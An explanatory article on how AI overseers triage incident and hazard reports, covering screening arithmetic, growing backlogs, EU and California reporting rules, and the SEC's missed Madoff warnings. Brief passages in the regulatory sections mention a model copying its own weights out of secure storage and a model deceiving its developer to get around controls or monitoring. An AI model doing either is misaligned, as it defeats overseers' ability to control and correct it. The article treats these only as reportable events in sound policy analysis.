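# Triage of AI incident and hazard reports by overseers with limited capacity

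## Why most reports cannot be investigated

Triage means sorting cases when there are more than anyone can deal with properly, as when a nurse in a crowded emergency department decides who sees a doctor first. Overseers of artificial intelligence have to sort reports in the same way. An overseer is any body that receives reports about AI systems and can act on them, such as a government regulator or the safety team inside an AI company. Users, employees, outside researchers and automated monitors report that an AI system has hurt someone or might. The overseer then has to decide, before any full investigation, which reports get attention, how soon and from whom.

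The number of AI incident and hazard reports is already large. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) gives monthly counts from the OECD's worldwide monitor. The count averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. No single office has to handle all of those, but one company can generate far more in a single category. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports that the company sent to one American clearinghouse between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day.

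### Incidents and hazards

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from hazards by whether harm has happened yet. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the patient takes it and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist spots the error first, it is a near miss, which the OECD counts as a hazard.

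Both categories have a serious tier, which covers deaths, serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and comparably grave harm of the other kinds. Perset and Aranda leave the exact threshold to each jurisdiction. They also note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which is hard to spot when reading reports one at a time.

Hazard reports are harder to judge than incident reports. An investigator can work backwards from the damage an incident leaves, such as an injured patient or a wrecked database, although whether the AI system caused it may still be disputed. The reader of a hazard report has to judge an event that has not occurred, often from ambiguous evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives an example: people talk to ChatGPT about violence in fictional, historical, political, personal or potentially dangerous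 ways, and the wording can be very similar.

Even if a year passes and nothing goes wrong, the overseer cannot tell whether the report was a false alarm, the developer quietly fixed the fault, or everyone was lucky. It therefore gets very little feedback on how good its past judgements about hazards were.

Hazards probably also far outnumber incidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety events did no harm and under 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. They do not claim that AI follows the hospital ratio, and nobody has measured the ratio for AI. They still want near misses reported, because severe harm is too rare to teach much by itself, but they warn that a reporting threshold that is too low can overwhelm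 the system.

### The stages a report passes through

A report can pass through seven stages between when it arrives and when its file is closed, and a serious one can get lost at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Staff or software log the report and check for basic facts | The form has no place for the detail that would have shown the danger |
| First reading | Someone reads enough to tell a safety problem from a product complaint | The reader takes an odd but accurate report for a crank's |
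| Ranking | Staff put the remaining reports in order | Vivid, well-written reports rise above dangerous ones |
| Assessment | A specialist judges whether the claim is plausible and how bad the harm could be | Nobody on the staff understands the claim |
| Investigation | Staff gather evidence beyond the report, such as logs, interviews and tests | Investigators accept the company's account without checking it |
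| Escalation | Someone passes the case to a person or body with the authority and the duty to decide on action | The case reaches someone who cannot act, or nobody thinks passing it on is their job |
| Closure | Staff record a decision and end the case | A file that staff closed for lack of time looks just like one they cleared |

In practice, these stages overlap, and an urgent report may go straight from first reading to escalation. Good information at the start makes the later stages easier. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, and a few jurisdictions already legally require companies to report some events, but neither measure increases the number of investigators.

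### The arithmetic of a screen

Around the time of the first reading or ranking, the overseer applies a screen, which is any person, written rule or piece of software that flags some reports for attention and leaves the rest. The screen can correctly flag a serious report, pass over a serious report, flag a report that turns out not to show a serious problem (a false alarm), or correctly leave such a report alone. A serious report that the screen passes over is a miss unless somebody picks it up later. A serious report that staff flag and read but close without effective action is also a miss.

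Two figures describe how good the screen is. Sensitivity is the share of serious reports that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-serious reports that it leaves unflagged.

Take an office that receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 10 are truly serious, and that has the staff to investigate 50. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.) Its screen has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which sounds respectable. A month's reports come out like this:

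| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not serious | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged reports are serious. That share, 8.3%, is the screen's positive predictive value, and it surprises people who expect a "90% accurate" screen to be right nine times in ten. It is low because the base rate, the share of all reports that are serious, is only 10 in 1,000. The screen wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 harmless reports, or 99, which is far more than the 9 serious reports it catches. If only one report in the 1,000 were serious, the same screen would have a positive predictive value of about 0.9%.

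The office also cannot investigate all 108 flagged reports. If it picks 50 of them at random, it should expect to find 50 × 9/108, or about 4, of the month's 10 serious reports. The screen misses one, and the other five are flagged but never investigated. This is still much better than having no screen, since 50 random picks from the full 1,000 would find, on average, one serious report every two months.

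The obvious remedy is a screen that catches everything, and it barely helps. With perfect sensitivity and the same specificity, the pile grows to 109 and the expected find rises from 4.2 to 4.6. Cutting false alarms does much more. For the whole pile to fit within the 50 available investigations, the 9 serious reports must share it with no more than 41 false alarms:

9 + 990 × (1 − specificity) ≤ 50

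which gives a specificity of about 96%. At that level the office can investigate everything it flags, and it finds 9 serious reports instead of 4. In practice a stricter screen usually loses some serious reports too. Even if sensitivity fell to 70% in the process, though, the office would find 7, which still beats 4.

Random picking is a pessimistic assumption, and staff who can tell better flags from worse ones will do better than 4. It is hard to know how much better for any real AI overseer, because outsiders seldom see the numbers needed to fill in the table. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the referrals covered most of the dangerous cases or a small fraction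 of them.

### Why the backlog keeps growing

In one month, the office flagged 108 reports and investigated 50, so 58 carry over. Another 58 join them each month, and after a year the backlog is 696. If staff investigate reports in order of arrival, a report arriving at that point waits about 14 months. After two years, the wait is about 28 months. The backlog never levels off, because it grows every month by the difference between arrivals and capacity. Working harder slows the growth but stops it only if capacity catches up with arrivals. Temporary staff can clear the backlog, but it starts growing again when they leave.

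This has happened in software security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws, and its analysts used to try to add details such as a severity score to every entry. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 never cleared. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at the agency, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

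NIST no longer tries to add details to every flaw in its catalogue. It adds them only to flaws that meet set criteria, and it has moved every backlogged entry from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and invites users to email if they spot one. The inflow has not slowed. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's disclosures had passed that number by mid-November. Finding out what an AI system did and why takes far more work than adding a severity score to a catalogue entry.

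An office that cannot read everything can keep the worst cases out of its backlog by taking them first, but some lower-ranked reports may then never be read. NIST had always prioritized the flaws in the KEV Catalog, which lists those that attackers are known to exploit, and none of them ended up in the backlog. Suppose, though, that an office can read 50 reports a month and works in strict priority order. A report that ranks 60th this month will never be opened if at least 50 new reports outrank it every month. Computer scientists call this starvation. It would be tolerable if the ranks were always right, but a rank may rest on a few minutes' reading. A serious report that gets a low score by mistake then never gets the second look that would correct the score.

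Cebrian and colleagues simulated an overseer that receives about 42 reports a month from ordinary users, organised volunteers and experts, and has enough capacity for half the work. When the overseer took reports in order of arrival, the backlog grew steadily. When it took the highest-priority reports first, the average potential damage in the reports it handled was about three times as high, and it handled very few low-priority ones.

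The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about any real office. The backlog follows from the decision to set capacity at half, and the damage scores come from distributions that the researchers chose. The simulated overseer also ranks reports by their true scores, which a real overseer would have to guess, so the simulation probably overstates how well strict priority works.

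### Short of hours, or short of expertise and authority

Capacity in these calculations means staff hours, and a shortage of hours is sometimes the problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. More readers would help, and so would screening that raises fewer false alarms.

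Other failures happen after someone has read the report. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it without telling the police. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, recounts that some OpenAI employees had urged the company to alert the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show the signs of "credible and imminent planning" that its policy required.

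It is not clear that a hundred more reviewers would have changed that outcome. The software had found the account and people had read the messages, but they lacked a good way to judge them, and the employees who were worried could not make the referral on their own. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company has also loosened its criteria, since a user may never mention a target, a method and a date in a chat. She wrote that the company would refer the account under the new rules. The judgement looks easier in hindsight than it was, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts led to no harm. Looser criteria will also send more false alarms to police forces, which have limited capacity too.

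Overseers do not always have both expertise and authority. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had ample legal power but still missed Bernard Madoff's fraud after repeated warnings. Bodies that collect reports to learn from them often have the expertise but lack the authority. Wei and Heim observe that people may trust an agency more when it cannot punish them, but such an agency also cannot penalise a company that ignores its findings.

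An office can be short of staff hours or of specialists, and hiring general readers fixes only the first shortage. Cebrian and colleagues expect that even scoring reports for priority may take specialised technical knowledge. An office may have the hours for 50 investigations a month, but if 30 of the flagged reports require judging how a model behaves under attack and its one qualified specialist can assess 10, the other 20 will wait however many general readers it hires.

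## Where AI incident and hazard reports go today

As of December 2026, laws direct AI companies' reports mainly to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. National regulators in the EU and a new office in New York are due to start receiving reports too. Users, researchers and employees can also report, mostly through voluntary channels.

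Three mandatory schemes already apply, at least formally:

| Scheme | What companies must report, and to whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents, to a national regulator or, for some systems, the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Formally in force, but the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 |
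| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (the most advanced general-purpose models) | Serious incidents, to the AI Office and sometimes national regulators | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Only as supporting data about a serious incident | In force; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, with one exception | In force since January 2026 |

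### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the product safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or does sensitive work listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or helping the police.

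An incident counts as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify because it leads to none of these.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part. A provider that has not connected an injury to its system can argue that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident, so the timing depends partly on how thoroughly the provider investigates.

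The provider may submit an incomplete first report, but it must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters more for AI than for most products because a provider can replace a model overnight.

Makers of AI medical devices already report injuries mostly under medical-device law, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of a faulty diagnostic system may therefore go to people who know more about devices than about AI.

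According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the article has applied since August 2, 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. On a natural reading, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until those rules start.

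The rules don't apply to systems on the market before those dates unless their designs change significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For example, a private employer's hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 and barely changed could discriminate against applicants in 2029, and its maker would not have to report it under Article 73.

Many of the authorities meant to receive reports are not ready either. EU countries had until August 2025 to designate them. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having notified a contact point, with Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain awaiting final national decisions. The Commission was also due to give companies guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It issued a draft that September but had still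 not published the final version in summer 2026.

That European Commission draft (2025) presents incident reporting as an early warning system. But only actual harm triggers a report, so the system can help prevent only later harms.

### The most advanced general-purpose models

Article 55 requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful models, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It doesn't set a deadline in days.

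The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. Under the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

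The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If someone dies in March and the company finds out in June that its chatbot played a part, the 10 days start in June.

The cybersecurity category is broader than the others. It includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A company has to report either event even if nobody is harmed.

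Companies mostly do not report other near misses. A signatory reports data on near misses only when it has found a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident, and it can leave that data out of its first report. The AI Office might therefore learn about many near misses only several weeks after the related incident. If no serious incident occurs, the Code does not require the company to report them at all.

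A company may also combine several similar incidents into one report if they happen close together. This saves everyone paperwork, but the number of reports then understates the number of incidents.

The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It says its first choice is technical discussions with companies, and that it may use these powers where discussions are not enough.

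### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning those that took an exceptionally large amount of computing power to train. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
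- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the term excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

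The fourth category in California's statute doesn't require harm, so it covers hazards, though only narrowly. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The European and Californian rules can treat the same event differently. If a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing visible with them, a company that has signed the EU's Code must tell the AI Office within five days, but it doesn't have to file an incident report with California unless the theft leads to death or injury. Neither set of rules requires a report when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose but a pharmacist spots the error in time.

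Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The 15-day duty applies to any frontier developer under the statute and in the Assembly's analysis, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as applying only to large developers.

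According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the closest California comes to routine hazard reporting. Its weakness is that the company both makes the assessment and writes the summary.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no reports are due under it yet. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

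### Reports from the public and from employees

People outside AI companies notice things that the companies miss, and they can report them through several channels. California has one confidential portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents as the law defines them, but an outsider will often struggle to tell whether an event qualifies. A relative of someone who died, for example, cannot know whether someone tampered with a model's weights.

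In the EU, people can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the Code as requiring signatories to let users and third parties report incidents through clear channels. The Code's wording is weaker, since signatories must inform outsiders of direct reporting channels "if available".

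Many developers have a report button, a safety email address or a programme that pays researchers for finding security flaws. These are product decisions that companies can change at will.

Employees may know about a hazard long before outsiders do. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that people who work with AI companies can use to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. SB 53 protects certain safety staff in California from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally.

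The Code of Practice also mentions internal channels, but only in a list of example signs of a "healthy risk culture". One sign is that staff use the channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. Others are yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy and anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. A company could promote a healthy risk culture in other ways and still comply.

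Reports can also go to public databases. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone and has editors review them before publication. The database can make an incident widely known, but it has no power over the company involved.

### How many reports arrive, and who reads them

There are almost no official figures for the mandatory schemes. Cal OES does not say on its portal page how many reports it has received or how many people read them. The European Commission says that the AI Office has set up "the structures and competencies" for enforcement, but gives no headcount or number of incident reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either office has a backlog.

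California should become a little more open from January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start producing a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the governor and the legislature, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. If only a few companies file reports, even a total may be hard to publish without identifying one of them.

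Indirect evidence suggests that resources are thin. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and they describe its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as underfunded and understaffed. They consider the shortage worse in the states, where most legislatures have no technical advisers of their own. The budget figure is old and belongs to a technical institute that does not receive any of these mandatory reports, so it gives only a sense of scale.

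The OECD's monitor bases its monthly counts, including the 2024 peak, on news coverage, though they are sometimes mistaken for counts of incoming reports. Software collects articles from news outlets and picks out the events that seem to involve AI. An event can be counted even if no company or victim files a report and no regulator opens a case.

The count can therefore rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because journalists find it more interesting. All three were probably happening in 2024, when the OECD reported a 53-fold increase in generative AI incidents and hazards since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The monitor also omits whatever never reaches the news, which includes most near misses inside companies. Its figures are useful for spotting kinds of harm that the reporting laws don't cover, but they are a poor guide to how many staff a regulator needs.

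### Which design choices create the work

Wei and Heim break the design of an incident reporting system into seven dimensions. Each affects triage in its own way:

| Dimension | Likely effect on triage |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Decides what counts as an important report: one that teaches something new, or one that justifies a penalty |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Opening a channel to the public can multiply the number of reports; the choice of recipient decides what expertise is on hand |
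| Type of incident | A narrow list keeps numbers down but shuts out unfamiliar harms |
| Level of risk materialisation | Decides whether hazards and near misses come in as well as actual harm |
| Enforcement | Penalties for silence bring in more reports, including defensive ones |
| Anonymity | Encourages nervous reporters, but can make follow-up questions impossible |
| Action after reporting | Sets how many hours each report takes |

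The number of reports depends mostly on who may submit them, which types of incident count and whether harm must have happened. The last probably matters most. Suppose a scheme receives 10 incident reports a year and spends 40 hours investigating each, or 400 hours in all. If it then accepts near misses and receives 300 for every incident, the top of the range that Wei and Heim cite from outside AI, it will have 3,000 more reports a year. Spending half an hour on each would take 1,500 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

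An office could handle that much reading. But if the reader sends just 5% of the near misses for full investigation, those 150 cases take another 6,000 hours. The staff time needed to accept hazard reports depends less on reading them than on how many the first reader sends for investigation.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events and leaving less serious harms to voluntary reports. They worry that broad or vague duties would bring in too many poor reports or discourage people from reporting. The laws in Europe and California broadly follow the advice on mandatory reporting. Voluntary reporting is much less developed, even though most hazard reports would have to come through it.

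### Who has to read, rank or answer

Article 73 puts the strictest duty on a recipient of reports. Within seven days of receiving a report, the market surveillance authority must take "appropriate measures" under EU product-safety law, which can include a recall if the system poses a serious risk. The authority must first judge how serious the risk is, possibly from an incomplete report, because the seven days start when the notification arrives. It must also tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, even if it took no action. Article 73 does not specify what the Commission must then do.

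The AI Office will face the same seven-day limit for many high-risk systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a deadline for the office to respond to reports about the models themselves. If a model severely disrupts a power grid, for example, the company must tell the office within two days and include any recommendation it has for what the office should do.

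A national authority with good grounds to suspect that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the Act can ask the office to look into the matter. The office must then say within four months whether it will use its powers, and explain why if it won't. When an ordinary person complains, the Digital Omnibus says only that the AI Office "may" use its powers.

California's statute makes a similar distinction. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The office could lawfully review none of the public reports, and the law sets no deadline for reviewing developers' reports.

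None of these texts specifies which report the recipient should take first. The closest thing to a ranking is the set of deadlines for companies, which must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days and a death within 10. That order makes sense if the aim is to stop damage that is still spreading, but it would be a strange ranking of severity, since it would put a long power cut above a series of deaths.

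Employees who report a danger within their company have the clearest right to a response, while someone who reports the same danger to the state may never hear back. SB 53 requires a large developer to give a safety employee monthly updates on its investigation of a concern they raised through the internal channel, and on what it has done in response. The developer must also normally share these concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter.

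## How the SEC received six warnings about Madoff and missed the fraud

No mandatory AI reporting scheme is old enough to have a thoroughly documented case of missed warnings, so this section examines a notorious one from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money rather than from profits. Senators put its size at $50 billion. The SEC had been receiving warnings about Madoff's business since 1992.

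Within days of Madoff's confession, H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, began investigating how the agency had missed the fraud. His team searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) lists six substantive complaints and two sceptical press articles. The SEC had carried out three examinations, which are inspections of a firm's business and records, and two investigations by its enforcement staff. None of the five verified Madoff's trades, most of which never took place, with an independent third party.

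### The six complaints

| When | Source | What the SEC learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff's | An unregistered company was offering "100%" safe investments with high, steady returns, and placed all the money with Madoff | One examination and one investigation, aimed mainly at the associate |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a derivatives expert | Madoff's returns and options trading were impossible | One investigation, after the 2005 version |
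| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager | Nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns, and he might not be trading the options he claimed | An examination |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners came across | The firm's own staff had concluded that Madoff was misrepresenting his trading | An examination |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Madoff's firm was secretive and might be running a massive scheme; the writer had withdrawn over $5 million | No separate inquiry |
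| December 2006, with additions in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's billions with money his firm controlled, and kept two sets of records | No separate inquiry |

The SEC could have ended the fraud in 1992. Its staff suspected the associate was running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the customers got their money back, but they investigated no further. They seem not to have considered that Madoff might have taken the refunds from his other clients. They looked at records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of share holdings, but they got those records from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that a request to DTC itself would have exposed him.

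In emails that examiners found in 2004, the writer used only public information to conclude that Madoff had to be misrepresenting his options trading. Traders can buy and sell options on an exchange or privately with another party. The exchanges did not handle enough options to accommodate the trades Madoff claimed. If he was trading privately, somebody had to be taking the other side of enormous bets, and the writer could not think who that would be.

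### What Markopolos sent in 2005

*Letter to SEC in 2005* (Skinner, 2008) quotes Markopolos describing himself as a derivatives expert who had managed "split strike conversion" products, the strategy Madoff claimed to use. In this strategy, an investor buys a basket of shares, buys options that limit the losses if prices fall, and sells options that give up some of the gains if prices rise. This makes returns smoother, but it shouldn't make losses almost disappear for years.

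Markopolos was also persistent. Kotz dates his earlier submissions to May 2000 and March 2001. Markopolos's own chronology, Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Harry timeline*, dates the second to October 2001, after an official in the SEC's Boston office called and asked him to resubmit the case.

The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and offered two explanations for them, front-running and a Ponzi scheme. In front-running, a broker sees a customer's large order and trades first, before the order moves the price. That would have been illegal, but the profits would have been real. Markopolos considered front-running unlikely and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

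The red flags varied in strength. Madoff was secretive, but so are plenty of honest money managers. His business had an odd structure. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* describes outside funds that sold his strategy under their own names while he secretly ran the money. The returns were suspiciously consistent. The strongest evidence was the volume of options, because the SEC could check trading records for those positions.

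SEC staff told Kotz's team that such a detailed complaint was very unusual, and some people who handled complaints directly had never seen one like it. The agency's Boston office understood it and wanted an investigation. At the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz described how Boston handed the case to New York, where Madoff was based. The head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart to stress how significant it was, and Boston checked a couple of weeks later that someone was working on it. New York opened a case, so the failure came after the complaint had been understood and given priority.

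### Doubts about the source

The New York staff soon found reasons to doubt Markopolos. Peter Lamore, an examiner who had recently inspected Madoff's firm, was helping the new investigation. In an email to two colleagues, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, Lamore (2005) wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money from the allegation and was on a "fishing expedition".

The message that Lamore was forwarding contained a good reason to think otherwise. In it, Markopolos explained that the SEC's reward applied only to insider-trading cases. He could therefore hope for a reward if Madoff was front-running, but not if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. As Kotz pointed out to the senators, a man who was only after the money would have pushed the front-running theory. (Congress has since extended SEC whistleblower awards to most kinds of securities violation.)

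Simona Suh, the staff attorney on the case, testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that her concern was Markopolos's lack of personal knowledge of the fraud. She said that most of his points amounted to arguing that the returns were too good to be true, and that the reward had not affected her view.

That is a fair summary of much of the complaint, but it was not a reason to set the complaint aside. Markopolos argued from public facts, and the SEC had the power to test his argument rather than take his word for it. Kotz asked the enforcement staff what more Markopolos could have given them, short of a confession from Madoff. Outside researchers who study AI models are often in the same position. They can show that a company's account of its model doesn't fit the evidence, but they cannot produce the company's internal documents.

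The staff also made little use of Markopolos himself. He offered to travel to New York on a week's notice. Suh's supervisor, Meaghan Cheung, spoke to him by phone, but Suh did not think Cheung ever met him. Suh asked Cheung about contacting the people named in his complaint, and Cheung said no. In December 2005 he wrote again, offering in *Update on Bernard Madoff* (Markopolos, 2005) to put the SEC in touch with Michael Ocrant, a journalist who had written one of the 2001 articles and was willing to meet.

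### The wrong kind of expertise

Suh had done few investigations of any kind. According to Kotz, nobody on the team had investigated a Ponzi scheme before or consulted the many colleagues who had.

The team had some trading expertise. Suh had heard that Lamore and another colleague were former traders, and both of them thought Madoff's strategy was common and "plain vanilla". They were right about the strategy, but its simplicity should have made the returns more worrying, because other people using it could not match his returns. Madoff told the investigators that he had a gut feel for the market from standing on the trading floor. Kotz said they accepted this because they did not understand how unusual his record was.

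An overseer of AI could make the same mistake even with a well-qualified team. Someone who knows how to train language models may have no experience checking whether a company's safety tests are sound, just as a trader may never have learned to check whether a trade exists.

Brokerage specialists carried out the SEC's 2004 and 2005 examinations, although the complaints concerned Madoff's investment management business, which these examiners did not understand well. They concentrated on front-running. Both teams discovered that his mysterious hedge fund business was making far more money than his well-known trading operation, and neither saw this as a cause for concern.

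Their narrow focus then affected the enforcement investigation. When the 2005 complaint arrived in New York, a senior examiner replied that it raised basically some of the same issues that his staff had already investigated. His staff had investigated front-running, but nobody had tested the Ponzi allegation. Suh knew the difference and regarded the Ponzi scheme as her focus, but by Kotz's account the investigation focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had told their customers enough. Madoff had to register in 2006, but the SEC unit that examines investment advisers never examined him afterwards.

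Lamore also gave Markopolos's complaint less weight because its allegations were familiar. But a hedge fund manager and the staff of another firm had raised some of the same doubts, which should have made the complaint more credible. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that nobody ever considered the complaints together. If an AI overseer merges duplicate reports to save time, it should at least record how many people sent them independently.

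### The checks that nobody finished

The 2004 and 2005 examinations were open at the same time, in Washington and New York, and neither office knew about the other. They found out when one team asked Madoff for information and he said he had already given it to their colleagues. The examiners, who had been about to confront him with inconsistencies in his story, were embarrassed.

The SEC had a database that should have shown the second team the first team's examination of Madoff. The first team had not entered it, a common omission at the time, and the second team had not checked the database.

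Madoff was also good at managing examiners. He sat with the junior ones for hours a day, dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. When they asked for something he didn't want to provide, he became aggressive, and their managers gave them too little support.

Even so, staff in both examinations and in the later investigation kept catching him in contradictions. They usually asked him to explain, and then accepted the explanation. On several occasions they came very close to an independent check:

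- Examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator, for trading data. They did not send it because they thought the reply would take too long to review.
- An assistant director asked a financial institution, which Madoff claimed to use for clearing his trades, about certain trades over a set period. The institution replied that there had been no activity in his account. The assistant director did nothing further, and the examiners said they never saw the reply.
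- Enforcement staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. He held none, and they left it there.
- Enforcement staff also drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades, then decided not to send it.

The examiners did not send the first NASD letter because they assumed the trades were real and expected it to bring back a huge amount of data. Kotz said that very little would have come back because the trades did not exist, and the gap would have been obvious at once. His team later compared customer statements with DTC's records for a few dates and saw the problem immediately.

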